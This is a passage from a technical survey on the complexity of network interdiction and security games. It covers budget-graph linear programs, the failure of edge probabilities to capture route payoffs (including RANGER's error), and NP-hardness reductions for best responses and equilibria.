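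The previous section used this theorem to show that if both players can compute best responses in polynomial time, they can also compute an equilibrium. With unequal costs, the same theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the separation problem for the interdictor's hull unless P = NP, because optimisation over the hull is the knapsack problem. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) restates a version of the theorem that needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether y is in K. Even deciding whether a list of edge probabilities is achievable within the budget is therefore hard.

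The game remains hard even when the path player can choose among many routes, a case the single-route proof does not cover. To decide whether the probabilities a(e) are achievable, let the routes be parallel roads, and let each road e have a penalty of 1 and a travel cost of 2 − a(e). An interdictor who hits road e with probability h(e) raises its expected cost to 2 − a(e) + h(e). The value of the game is therefore at least 2 exactly when some mixed strategy has h(e) ≥ a(e) on every road. The interdictor can always hit a road less often, so this happens exactly when the probabilities a(e) are achievable.

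For the probabilities (1/3, 1, 1), the travel costs are 5/3, 1 and 1. At equilibrium the path player takes each road with probability 1/3, and the interdictor hits the three roads with probabilities 2/9, 8/9 and 8/9. The value is 17/9, which is below 2, so the probabilities (1/3, 1, 1) are not achievable.

Xu proves a general result of this type for security games, in which a defender protects a set of targets and an attacker picks one. For any fixed collection of target sets that the defender may protect, computing a best response and computing an equilibrium reduce to each other in polynomial time. In the zero-sum case, such a game is a path-versus-interdiction game on parallel roads, with one road for each target.

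Another result that Xu takes from Grötschel and colleagues is that any point in an N-dimensional polytope is a mixture of at most N + 1 corner points. On a map with 600 edges, some equilibrium strategy of the interdictor therefore uses at most 601 interdiction sets. The size of the mixed strategy is thus not the obstacle, though finding those sets may be difficult. Wang, Liu and Shroff (2017), in *Non-additive Security Games*, apply the same decomposition when payoffs depend on combinations of targets. They add a probability for each combination that matters, which works if only polynomially many combinations do.

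### A linear program that grows with the budget

When the interdiction costs are small whole numbers, the knapsack problem is easy. Let V(i, b) be the largest total value that items 1 to i can provide with total weight at most b. Either the best choice leaves item i out or it includes it, so

V(i, b) = max{ V(i − 1, b), V(i − 1, b − wᵢ) + pᵢ },

where the second option is available only if wᵢ ≤ b. Filling in a table of these numbers, a method called *dynamic programming*, takes about n × W steps. This is not polynomial in the length of the input, because writing down a budget of 1,000,000 takes seven digits while the table needs a million columns. Computer scientists call such a running time *pseudo-polynomial*, and they call a problem *weakly NP-hard* if it is NP-hard but has an algorithm of this kind.

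Černý and colleagues note that dynamic programming gives exact best responses if either the interdiction costs or the penalties are whole numbers. Whole-number costs are the safer assumption, because when the path player mixes routes, the item values P(e) r(e) are usually fractions even if the penalties P(e) are whole numbers.

Černý and colleagues use dynamic programming only for best responses, but the same table leads to an exact linear program for the whole game. Number the edges of the road network e₁ to eₘ, and draw a second graph, the *budget graph*. Its node (i, b) means that the interdictor has decided about the first i edges and spent b. Two arcs leave each node (i − 1, b):

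- a "skip" arc to (i, b), and
- a "hit" arc to (i, b + C(eᵢ)), if this does not exceed the budget B.

The paths from (0, 0) to the last column correspond one-to-one with the interdiction sets within the budget. In the example with costs 3, 2 and 2 and a budget of 5, there are seven paths, one for each subset except the full set.

A mixed strategy of the interdictor is now a unit flow z through the budget graph, and h(eᵢ) is the total flow on the hit arcs of stage i. Kaibel (2011), in *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization*, describes this construction for the knapsack problem and explains that the flows produce exactly the convex hull of the knapsack sets. Both players therefore choose flows, as in the patrol game at the end of the previous section. In the interdictor's linear program for equal costs, two new constraints replace 0 ≤ h(e) ≤ 1 and Σ_e h(e) ≤ k:

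h(eᵢ) = total z on the hit arcs of stage i,
z a unit flow through the budget graph.

Flow decomposition turns z into a list of interdiction sets and their probabilities, and each set on the list respects the budget.

The path player's program is the dual:

minimise Σ_e T(e) r(e) + g(0, 0)
subject to g(i − 1, b) ≥ g(i, b) for every skip arc,
g(i − 1, b) ≥ g(i, b + C(eᵢ)) + P(eᵢ) r(eᵢ) for every hit arc,
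g = 0 in the last column, and r a unit flow through the road network.

Here g(i, b) is an upper bound on the expected penalty the interdictor can still add after spending b on the first i edges. The inequalities are the dynamic program for the interdictor's best response, run from the last edge back to the first.

The budget graph has (m + 1)(B + 1) nodes and at most 2m(B + 1) arcs. With 600 edges and a budget of 100, it has about 61,000 nodes and up to about 121,000 arcs, which a modern solver can handle. With a budget of a million, it has up to about 1.2 billion arcs. A planner can shrink the graph by measuring costs in coarser units and rounding the budget down. Rounding every cost up gives a lower bound on the value of the game, and rounding every cost down gives an upper bound.

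Some growth with the budget is unavoidable in this approach. The *extension complexity* of a polytope is the smallest number of inequalities needed to describe it when extra variables are allowed. *Extension Complexity of Formal Languages* (2016) notes that for knapsack polytopes this number can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of items, although it stays manageable when the weights and the capacity are small. Unlike the obstacle posed by NP-hardness, this one would remain even if P equals NP.

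A similar linear program solves Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the one who sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) uses a layered graph whose nodes represent how many troops a commander has already placed. With N troops and K battlefields, the program has on the order of N²K variables and constraints. The earlier algorithm used the ellipsoid method and took on the order of N¹²K⁴ steps, too slow to be useful in practice.

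These programs also work only for zero-sum games. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, study versions where one commander's gain need not be the other's loss. They prove that approximating an equilibrium to high accuracy is PPAD-hard even with only two battlefields. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them in general.

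For a single best response, dynamic programming is usually faster than a linear program on the budget graph, as *Arc Flow Formulations Based on Dynamic Programming* (2020) notes for the knapsack problem. This favours the double oracle algorithm, which alternates between a shortest-path solver and a knapsack solver. When budgets are too large for exact dynamic programming, the knapsack solver can use a fast approximation algorithm instead, since *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) shows that approximate best responses suffice to compute approximately optimal strategies.

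### Several hits on the same edge

The interdictor mentioned in the previous section makes b independent hits, possibly several on the same edge. Its problem is a linear program if each hit adds the same amount to an edge's cost. Holzmann and Smith (2021), in *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies*, prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning hard even when all the numbers are small, both when later hits may add more than earlier ones and when they may add less. This hardness does not come from a knapsack problem, since every hit uses the same share of the budget.

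Holzmann's dissertation covers the case where the interdictor may use different probabilities for each hit. If later hits add more than earlier ones, using the same probabilities for every hit is optimal, but finding those probabilities is hard. If later hits add less, a linear program finds the best expected number of hits on each edge, but dividing these numbers among the separate draws is hard.

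The second proof uses the *3-partition problem*, the problem of deciding whether 3q whole numbers with total qM can be split into q groups of three that each add up to M. Each number lies strictly between M/4 and M/2. For each number s, Holzmann creates a parallel road whose cost is 0 if the interdictor doesn't hit it and M/s if the interdictor hits it one or more times. The interdictor makes q hits and wants every road to have an expected cost of at least 1, so it must hit road s with probability at least s/M. These probabilities add up to exactly q, so the interdictor can never hit the same road twice. If the hits are drawn independently, this requires assigning each road to a single draw. The probabilities within a draw add up to 1, so the numbers assigned to it add up to M, and the draws provide the required groups.

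Holzmann also gives an approximation algorithm for this case. It assigns each edge the whole-number part of its expected hits outright and spreads the remainder evenly over the remaining draws. The algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement over the whole-number hits alone. Exact solutions are harder to compute. For general cost functions, Holzmann tried an integer program based on 50 random samples, but its basic form solved only 3 of 15 10-node test networks within two hours.

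The hardness in both cases comes from the independent draws. In the 3-partition example, an interdictor who coordinates the hits can use comb sampling, which produces the probabilities s/M without hitting any road twice, and no grouping is needed. More generally, the interdictor's choices can be represented by a budget graph, where node (i, b′) means that b′ hits have been used on the first i edges and each outgoing arc corresponds to a possible number of hits on the next edge. The expected cost of every edge is then linear in the flow, no matter how its cost grows with the number of hits. The graph has on the order of m × b² arcs, so a coordinated interdictor can compute an optimal strategy by linear programming in polynomial time if the input lists each edge's cost for every number of hits up to b.

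Coordination can also make the interdictor more effective. Holzmann's five-edge example has a direct edge and two routes of two edges each, and the interdictor makes two hits. The independent draws described in the first section raise the expected cost of the cheapest route to about 5.43. The best coordinated strategy puts both hits on the same edge, choosing the direct edge with probability 0.32, the second edge of the upper route with probability 0.53, and the second edge of the lower route with probability 0.15. All three routes then have an expected cost of about 6.19. Independent draws suit separate teams that cannot communicate, but a single planner who controls both hits has no reason to use them.

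## Capture payoffs: what edge probabilities leave out

The capture payoff on a given route depends on the probability of catching the path player at least once. Edge probabilities determine only the average number of checkpoints the path player would meet on that route, which can be very different from the probability of capture.

### Sums and unions

Let h(e) again be the probability that the interdictor hits edge e. If the path player takes path f, then

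probability of capture = Σ_{e ∈ f} h(e) − (expected number of hits on f beyond the first).

Capture is a union of events, one for each edge of the path. Its probability equals the sum of the edge probabilities only if the interdictor never hits two edges of the path at once. Otherwise the sum is too high by an amount that depends on which edges the interdictor hits together, and the edge probabilities do not include that information.

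Suppose a route has two edges and the interdictor hits each with probability 1/2. If one coin toss decides whether to hit both edges or neither, the capture probability is 1/2. If each edge has a separate toss, it is 3/4. If one toss decides which of the two edges to hit, it is 1. The edge probabilities are the same in all three cases. In general, the edge probabilities h(e) imply only that the capture probability is at least the largest h(e) on the route and at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is larger.

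### RANGER's mistake on a four-edge network

RANGER, a method by Tsai and colleagues for placing checkpoints in cities, ignores this difference. It solves a small linear program for the edge probabilities, treating their sum along a route as the capture probability, and then samples placements that match those edge probabilities. Jain and colleagues give an example where no way of sampling can correct the result. Their experiments on road maps also led them to judge RANGER unready for deployment.

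Three parallel edges lead from the start node to target 1, which is worth 1. A single further edge leads from target 1 to target 2, which is worth 2. The interdictor has two checkpoints. By symmetry, we can give each parallel edge the same probability a, and we call the probability of the last edge b. RANGER makes the two targets equally attractive and uses up both checkpoints:

1 · (1 − a) = 2 · (1 − a − b)
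3a + b = 2.

The solution is a = 3/5 and b = 1/5, so RANGER predicts capture probabilities of 3/5 on the way to target 1 and 4/5 on the way to target 2. These would leave the path player with 2/5 either way.

The interdictor cannot achieve a capture probability of 4/5 on every route to target 2, because it would have to avoid ever blocking the last edge and a parallel edge on the same day. The edge probabilities add up to 2, so the interdictor uses both checkpoints every day, and whenever one is on the last edge, the other is on a parallel edge.

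Suppose the path player picks a parallel edge at random and heads for target 2. The last edge is open with probability 4/5. In that case both checkpoints are on parallel edges, and the path player has picked the open one with probability 1/3. The path player therefore succeeds with probability 4/15 and earns 8/15 on average, a third more than RANGER predicts. Jain and colleagues mistakenly put this payoff at 4/5 or more. It reaches 4/5 only if the interdictor always pairs the last edge with the same parallel edge. Pairing it equally often with each gives a payoff of 8/15, which agrees with their general formula.

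To find the true optimum, we need probabilities for whole placements. There are six ways to use both checkpoints. Let x be the probability of each of the three placements on two parallel edges, and y the probability of each of the three placements on one parallel edge and the last edge. A given parallel edge belongs to two placements of the first kind and one of the second, so the interdictor catches a path player heading for target 1 with probability 2x + y. On the way to target 2, the other two placements that block the last edge also help, which gives 2x + 3y. The equations are now

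1 · (1 − 2x − y) = 2 · (1 − 2x − 3y)
3x + 3y = 1.

They give x = 2/9 and y = 1/9, and the path player's payoff is 4/9 at either target. The interdictor blocks the last edge with probability 1/3 instead of RANGER's 1/5.

The path player can also guarantee 4/9 by taking each of the three routes to target 1 with probability 2/9 and each of the three routes to target 2 with probability 1/9. If the interdictor blocks two parallel edges, the routes through the third yield 2/9 · 1 + 1/9 · 2 = 4/9. If it blocks one parallel edge and the last edge, the two open routes to target 1 yield 2 · 2/9 · 1 = 4/9. The value of the game is therefore 4/9.

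### An error without limit

If target 2 is worth H instead of 2, the same equations give a = (H + 1)/(2H + 1) and b = (H − 1)/(2H + 1) for RANGER, and the value of the game is 2H/(3(H + 1)).

| Worth of target 2 | Payoff RANGER predicts | Lowest possible payoff with RANGER's edge probabilities | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 16.9 | 0.66 |

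As H grows, a and b both approach 1/2, so their sum approaches 1. RANGER predicts that the path player reaches target 2 with probability 1/(2H + 1), which shrinks fast enough to cancel the growth of H. The true probability is at least (1 − b)/3, which approaches 1/6, so the path player's payoff exceeds H/6. An interdictor who always blocks the last edge and one random parallel edge holds the payoff to 2/3, however large H is. The ratio between RANGER's result and the optimum therefore grows roughly as H/4.

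The capture probabilities need not be so far off. Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, considers an interdictor who hits each edge independently with its assigned probability. On every route, the capture probability is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the sum of the edge probabilities (or of 1, if the sum exceeds 1). But the path player's payoff depends on the probability of escape. If RANGER predicts a capture probability of 99% and the interdictor achieves 70%, the path player escapes 30 times as often as predicted. If the number of checkpoints is fixed, independent draws will also call for more than that number on some days.

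### A path player who needs a memory

The path player's edge probabilities are incomplete in the same way. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý and colleagues give a five-layer example. The path player chooses an upper or lower edge, passes through a middle node, chooses upper or lower again, and ends at a single node. A patrol chooses the upper or lower side at the start, stays on it, and catches the path player if the two ever use the same edge.

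A path player who switches sides always runs into the patrol, either before or after the middle node. One who stays on the same side gets through if the patrol is on the other. The path player's only equilibrium strategy is to stay on the upper side or stay on the lower side, each with probability 1/2, which succeeds half the time.

At the middle node, this path player has to remember which side the route came from. A strategy is *Markovian* if the choice of the next edge depends only on the current node. Suppose a Markovian path player goes up with probability p at the first choice and q at the second. The player succeeds with probability pq if the patrol is on the lower side, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if it is on the upper side. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. A Markovian path player can therefore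 guarantee only 1/4, which is half the value of the game.

With p = q = 1/2, the Markovian strategy has the same edge probabilities as the equilibrium strategy, so both would be optimal under the additive payoff. Under the capture payoff, the difference between them grows with the number of choices. If the path player makes ten such choices and the patrol still stays on one side, the strategy with memory succeeds half the time, while a Markovian strategy guarantees a success probability of at most 1/1,024.

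Splitting the middle node into two copies, one for each side of arrival, would restore the memory. In a larger network, however, remembering the whole route so far requires a separate node for every partial route, and there can be exponentially many.

### One checkpoint or one target

With a single checkpoint, as in Washburn and Wood's smuggling game, the sum of the edge probabilities along a route is exactly the capture probability. Several checkpoints are also easy to handle if there is only one target. Let c be the number of edges in the smallest cut between the start node and the target, and let k ≤ c be the number of checkpoints. The interdictor can place the checkpoints on k random edges of the cut. Every route crosses the cut, so the capture probability is at least k/c. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, there are c routes that share no edges. If the path player picks one of these at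 random, each checkpoint lies on at most one of them, so the capture probability is at most k/c. The value of the game is therefore (1 − k/c) times the worth of the target.

The same argument works for several targets of equal worth, since we can connect them to one common end node with edges the interdictor cannot block. A counterexample to RANGER like the one above therefore needs targets of unequal worth.

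### A theorem about partially ordered sets

When targets differ in worth, the interdictor wants higher capture probabilities on some routes than on others. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, give conditions under which this is possible on a network without cycles. Suppose that the interdictor wants to hit each edge e with probability exactly h(e), and to catch the path player on each path f with probability at least π(f), where no π(f) exceeds 1. Some distribution over sets of edges achieves this if

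1. Σ_{e ∈ f} h(e) ≥ π(f) for every path f, and
2. π(f) + π(g) = π(f′) + π(g′) whenever f and g share an edge, and f′ and g′ are the paths that result from swapping the parts of f and g after that edge.

The theorem holds for any finite *partially ordered set*, a set where some elements come before others but some pairs may have no order. The edges of an acyclic network form such a set if one edge comes before another when some path uses them in that order. A path from start to end is then a *maximal chain*, an ordered sequence that we can't add any element to.

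The first condition is necessary because the probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities of its events. The theorem fails without the second condition, although that condition is not necessary in every case. In a counterexample by Dahan and colleagues, the set has six elements and the paths are 1-3-5, 1-4-5, 1-4-6, 2-4-5 and 2-4-6. Elements 1, 4 and 5 have probability 0.4 each, and the others have probability 0. The required capture probability is 0.4 for path 2-4-6 and 0.8 for every other path.

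Every path satisfies the first condition. But path 1-3-5 reaches 0.8 only if the interdictor never hits elements 1 and 5 together. Paths 1-4-6 and 2-4-5 similarly rule out hitting 1 with 4 and 4 with 5. Hits on 1, 4 and 5 would then be mutually exclusive events with probability 0.4 each, which is impossible because their total, 1.2, exceeds 1. The second condition fails because 1-4-5 and 2-4-6 together require 1.2, while 1-4-6 and 2-4-5 together require 1.6.

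The second condition always holds on an acyclic network if the requirements have the *affine* form

π(f) = 1 − Σ_{e ∈ f} μ(e)

for some fixed numbers μ(e) between 0 and 1, since swapping the ends of two paths only rearranges the same edges. For affine requirements, Dahan and colleagues find the distribution in polynomial time. Matuschke gives a simpler method that also works on directed networks with cycles:

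1. Give each edge the length h(e) + μ(e), and let α(e) be the shortest distance from the start node to the beginning of e. If this is more than 1 − h(e), set α(e) to 1 − h(e).
2. Draw a random number τ between 0 and 1.
3. Hit every edge for which α(e) ≤ τ < α(e) + h(e).

As in comb sampling, each edge gets an interval of length h(e), so the interdictor hits it with the right probability. The interval's position now depends on how far the edge is from the start.

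To show that the capture probabilities are high enough, we add a gap of length μ(e) after the interval of each edge e on any given path. The first interval begins at 0. Each later interval begins no later than the end of the previous gap, because α measures shortest distances. The last gap ends at 1 or beyond, because the first condition makes every path at least 1 unit long. The intervals and gaps therefore cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The gaps have total length Σ μ(e), so τ falls into at least one interval with probability at least 1 − Σ μ(e), which is π(f).

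One run of Dijkstra's algorithm computes all the distances. On a network with m edges, the interdictor needs at most 2m + 1 different sets.

### What a fixed number of checkpoints changes

Matuschke's method can produce the capture probabilities that RANGER predicted for the four-edge network. To express the requirements of 3/5 and 4/5 in affine form, we add an imaginary edge from each target to a common end node, with μ = 2/5 for target 1 and μ = 1/5 for target 2. Each of the three parallel edges gets the distance interval from 0 to 3/5, and the last edge gets the interval from 3/5 to 4/5. The interdictor therefore blocks all three parallel edges with probability 3/5, only the last edge with probability 1/5, and nothing with probability 1/5.

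This strategy uses two checkpoints on average, but three on most days. RANGER's prediction fails only because the interdictor has exactly two checkpoints every day. If the budget limited only the average number of checkpoints, RANGER's linear program would be exact on every directed network. To hold the path player's payoff to v, the interdictor needs a capture probability of 1 − v/W(t) on every path to target t (or 0, if v exceeds W(t)). This probability depends only on the target, so it has the affine form.

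Matuschke also determines how far the result extends to families of sets other than paths that the interdictor wants to hit. For affine requirements, the first condition is sufficient exactly when the family has the *weak max-flow/min-cut property*, meaning that the maximum flow equals the minimum cut for every choice of capacities. The paths of a directed network have this property. For general families, deciding whether given probabilities are achievable is NP-complete, even if no set has more than three elements.

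### Interdiction that costs money

Dahan and colleagues apply their theorem to a game where the interdictor may hit any number of edges but pays d(e) for each. The path player sends goods along one or more paths, up to a capacity c(e) on each edge, and pays a transport cost b(f) for every unit sent along path f. A unit is lost if the interdictor hits any edge of its path. To keep the formulas short, let each unit be worth 1 to the path player if it arrives and 1 to the interdictor if it doesn't.

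The game is not zero-sum, because each player incurs costs that the other does not receive. But there is a zero-sum game in which each player's payoff differs from the original only by terms that player cannot influence, so the two games have the same equilibria.

The path player's equilibrium flow solves a linear program. Writing x(f) for the amount sent along path f, it is

maximise Σ_f (1 − b(f)) x(f)
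subject to total flow on e ≤ c(e) and total flow on e ≤ d(e) for every edge e,
x(f) ≥ 0 for every path f.

The limit d(e) is there because the interdictor would profit from hitting any edge that carries more than d(e). The program has one variable per path, but an equivalent version with one variable per edge is a standard minimum-cost flow problem.

The dual variables describe the interdictor's strategy. Let h(e) be the dual variable for the limit d(e), and μ(e) the one for the capacity c(e). The interdictor should hit edge e with probability h(e), and should catch goods on path f with probability at least 1 − b(f) − Σ_{e ∈ f} μ(e). This requirement is affine because a path's transport cost is the sum of its edges' costs. The dual constraints are the first condition of the theorem, so a suitable distribution exists. On every path that carries goods, the required capture probability equals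 the sum of the edge probabilities, so the interdictor never hits two edges of such a path at once.

Suppose two parallel roads have transport costs of 0.2 and 0.4 per unit, interdiction costs of 3 and 1, and capacities of 5 each. The path player sends 3 units along the first road and 1 along the second, and the interdictor hits the roads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Neither player makes a profit. If the capacity of the first road falls to 2, the interdictor stops hitting it, since 2 units are not worth an attack that costs 3. The path player then earns 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

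Dahan and colleagues compute an equilibrium on an acyclic network with n nodes and m edges in O(n²m³) steps. Matuschke's method extends the polynomial-time result to networks with cycles. But Matuschke notes that the game becomes NP-hard if the interdictor has a fixed budget, even on an acyclic network with equal interdiction costs and free transport. The single-target game above avoids this hardness because no capacities restrict the path player.

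### Defenders who act independently

If the rules of a game make interceptions independent, the probability of getting through is the product of the probabilities of escaping each one, so the individual probabilities are again enough. *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks* (Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński, 2023) studies a game of this type, which Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta introduced. The path player chooses a target node and a path to it. Every node j has its own defender, who chooses a probability x(j) of stopping anyone who arrives there, at a cost that rises increasingly steeply with x(j). A path player who gets past every defender on the path, including the one at the target, earns b(j), the value of the target j.

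The defenders' probabilities follow from the path player's indifference between targets. Suppose that the path player sometimes attacks node k and sometimes continues through k to attack node j. Having got past k, the path player must earn as much from stopping there as from going on, so

b(k) = b(j)(1 − x(j)), which gives x(j) = 1 − b(k)/b(j).

For example, suppose node 1 is worth 4, node 2 behind it is worth 10, and each defender loses 1 in a successful attack and x²/2 for protection. Then x(2) = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Solving the remaining equations gives x(1) ≈ 0.23, and the path player attacks node 2 about 77% of the time and earns about 3.1 on average. The probability of capture on the way to node 2 is about 0.69, less than the 0.83 obtained by adding the two interception probabilities.

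On a general network, the hard part is finding which nodes the path player ever attacks. The defenders of the other nodes spend nothing, so the path player passes through freely. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński remove these nodes, preserving the routes that led through them, until the path player can reach every remaining node along a path of increasing worth. Equations like the one above then determine an equilibrium. The algorithm takes on the order of n⁴ steps for n nodes, provided no two nodes have the same worth.

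The defenders in this game have no common budget, and each cares only about attacks on its own node, so the algorithm does not carry over to a single interdictor who must divide a fixed number of checkpoints among a network's edges.

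## Capture payoffs: hard best responses and hard equilibria

Under the capture payoff, the players have to choose distributions over whole routes and whole interdiction sets, because edge probabilities don't carry enough information. An algorithm that builds these distributions step by step needs to compute best responses. Both players' best-response problems are NP-hard even with one start node, one target and equal interdiction costs, although an equilibrium is easy to compute in that setting.

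### Set cover and the interdictor's best response

The *set cover problem* asks whether some k sets from a given collection together contain every element. It stays NP-hard if the collection includes every one-element set. Jain and colleagues turn it into a best-response problem for an interdictor with k checkpoints:

1. Draw a start node, a middle node and a target.
2. For each element, draw one edge from the start to the middle node and one from the middle node to the target.
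3. For each set with two or more elements, draw a loop at the middle node.
4. Give the path player one route for each element. It takes the element's edge to the middle node, goes around the loop of every set that contains the element, and takes the element's edge to the target. All these routes are equally likely.

Loops are the only edges the routes share. A checkpoint on a loop catches the route of every element in that set, and a checkpoint anywhere else catches one route, just as a one-element set covers one element. The interdictor can therefore catch the path player with certainty exactly when k sets cover all the elements.

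Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the larger sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The route for element 1 goes around both loops, and the other two routes go around one loop each. Two checkpoints, one on each loop, catch all three routes, but a single checkpoint catches at most two.

These routes pass through the middle node several times, but the proof does not depend on that. *Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) uses a version where each set has a separate edge with its own two endpoints. An element's route runs through the edges of its sets one after another and visits no node twice.

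If k is a small fixed number, the interdictor can try every placement. For example, there are only 179,700 ways to place two checkpoints on 600 edges. The problem becomes hard when k grows with the network.

### Satisfiability and the path player's best response

For the path player, Jain and colleagues use *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. For n variables and m clauses, the reduction builds a chain of m + n stages:

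1. Each clause gets a stage with three parallel edges, labelled with its three literals.
2. Each variable x gets a stage with two parallel edges, labelled x and ¬x.
3. The interdictor has one interdiction set for each of the 2n literals, containing every edge with that label, and plays each set with probability 1/(2n).

Every route crosses all the variable stages, so for each variable it uses an edge labelled x or one labelled ¬x. At least n of the 2n sets therefore catch it. The capture probability is 1/2 if the route never uses both a variable and its negation, and higher otherwise. A route with capture probability 1/2 gives a satisfying assignment, since its labels are consistent and include a literal from every clause. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives such a route. A path player who could always compute a best response could therefore solve 3-SAT.

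Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the formula (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄), which produces six stages and eight interdiction sets. A route that takes x₁ in both clause stages and then x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ intersects four of the eight sets. A route that takes ¬x₂ in the first clause and x₂ in the second intersects both sets for x₂ and one for each other variable, so its capture probability is at least 5/8.

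The interdiction sets in this reduction grow with the formula, but the path player's problem is hard even when each set has only two checkpoints. Černý and colleagues prove a related result for moving patrols by reduction from the problem of satisfying as few clauses as possible. For static checkpoints, a short proof uses the *maximum cut problem*, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

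Any graph can be turned into a chain of stages, one for each node, with an upper and a lower road at each stage. For each graph edge, between nodes a and b, the interdictor has two interdiction sets. One contains the upper road at a and the lower road at b, and the other contains the lower road at a and the upper road at b. The interdictor chooses each set with equal probability. A route divides the nodes into two groups, those where it takes the upper road and those where it takes the lower road. If a and b are in the same group, the route runs into both sets for that edge. If they are in different groups, it avoids one of them. The probability of escape is therefore the number of graph edges between the two groups, divided by twice the total number of edges. For a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the best route escapes with probability 2/6.

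### An easy equilibrium with hard best responses

The previous section showed that in a game with a single target, the equilibrium capture probability is k/c, where c is the number of edges in a minimum cut and k ≤ c. The argument also gives a fast algorithm:

1. Compute a maximum flow with a capacity of 1 on every edge. This yields c routes that share no edges, together with a minimum cut of c edges.
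2. Let the path player take each of the c routes with probability 1/c.
3. Arrange the edges of the cut in a circle. Let the interdictor pick one of them at random and block it and the next k − 1.

The interdictor blocks each edge of the cut with probability k/c, as the earlier argument requires, so the two strategies are an equilibrium. Each player mixes at most c pure strategies. If k is larger than c, the interdictor blocks the whole cut.

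This algorithm also solves the networks from the hardness proofs. In the set cover example, the three edges out of the start node form a minimum cut, so an interdictor with two checkpoints catches the path player with probability 2/3. The path player skips the loops and goes straight through the middle node. The interdictor faces a set cover problem only if the path player needlessly goes around the loops, and by solving it the interdictor catches that player with certainty. In the 3-SAT network, each variable stage has two edges, so two checkpoints on one stage stop every route. The interdictor in the reduction spreads its checkpoints so badly that the path player may get through half the time.

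A best-response algorithm has to handle any strategy the opponent might play, including bad ones, while an equilibrium algorithm only has to find one pair of good strategies. Here it can also use the cut and the separate routes to prove that the strategies are good. Černý and colleagues warn that without such a proof, even checking a proposed equilibrium may be difficult when best responses are hard to compute.

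Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013), in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, credit Washburn and Wood with the minimum-cut solution for one target or several targets of equal worth, but say that it does not generalise to targets of unequal worth.

### When best responses and equilibria are equally hard

Easy best responses do not guarantee an easy equilibrium either. In a non-zero-sum game given as a full payoff table, a player can compute a best response by comparing the entries, but finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, as Xu notes.

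The two problems are equally hard in the security games covered by Xu's own theorem, mentioned in the section on unequal interdiction costs. This holds for zero-sum games and for several kinds of equilibrium in non-zero-sum games, including the one where the defender commits to a mixed strategy first.

The theorem requires an equilibrium algorithm that works for arbitrary payoffs. The earlier proof that a list of edge probabilities can be hard to check used this freedom to give each edge a travel cost fitted to the probability being checked, and then read the answer off the value of the game. In the capture game with one target, the only payoff is the worth of that target, and changing it only rescales the game, so an algorithm for this game cannot be used to check such a list.

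The theorem does apply if the path player must choose from a short list of routes and each route has its own value. The routes then correspond to Xu's targets, and each interdiction set protects the routes it blocks. Finding the interdictor's best response is NP-hard because it includes set cover as a special case, so by the theorem computing an equilibrium is NP-hard too.

This is not a proof for road networks with several targets, where a route's value depends only on where it ends. Routes that share an edge can also swap endings, which creates routes that were not on the list.

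### Games whose equilibria are hard

*Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2017) studies police cars that move through a city to intercept a fleeing bank robber, who chooses both a route and a speed. The paper proves that computing an equilibrium is NP-hard, again by a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable has a police car that turns one way for true and the other way for false. Each clause has a road to an exit and three more police cars, one for each literal. A literal's car must guard side roads unless the variable's car has already closed them, so it is free to guard the clause's road exactly when its literal is true. The police can therefore close every escape route at once only if the formula is satisfiable.

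Černý and colleagues simplify the construction for their layered graphs, where a single patrol and the path player each choose a path:

1. The patrol's path has one stage for each variable, and the patrol chooses true or false at each stage.
2. The path player picks a clause and follows the path that belongs to it.
3. The patrol intercepts the path player if any of its choices makes the clause true.

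If the formula is satisfiable, the patrol can always follow a satisfying assignment, and the path player never gets through. Conversely, if the path player never gets through at equilibrium, every assignment the patrol uses with positive probability must satisfy every clause, since otherwise the path player could pick an unsatisfied clause and sometimes escape. The value of the game is therefore zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

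An example with two variables and two-literal clauses illustrates this. The clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y and ¬x ∨ y all hold if both variables are true, so the value is 0. Adding the clause ¬x ∨ ¬y makes the formula unsatisfiable. Each of the four assignments then violates exactly one of the four clauses, both players choose uniformly at random, and the path player escapes with probability 1/4. In general, if a formula with m clauses is unsatisfiable, a path player who picks a clause at random escapes with probability at least 1/m. Even approximating the value with an additive error below 1/(2m) is therefore NP-hard.

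The hardness proof in *Contested Logistics* depends much less on the opponent. The path player plans routes for several vehicles at once to deliver as many goods as possible. In the encoding of a formula with m clauses, one large truck drives past the variables and visits either a "true" or a "false" depot for each. Each clause has a small truck that can take one package to any depot that makes the clause true. The large truck can collect all m packages exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

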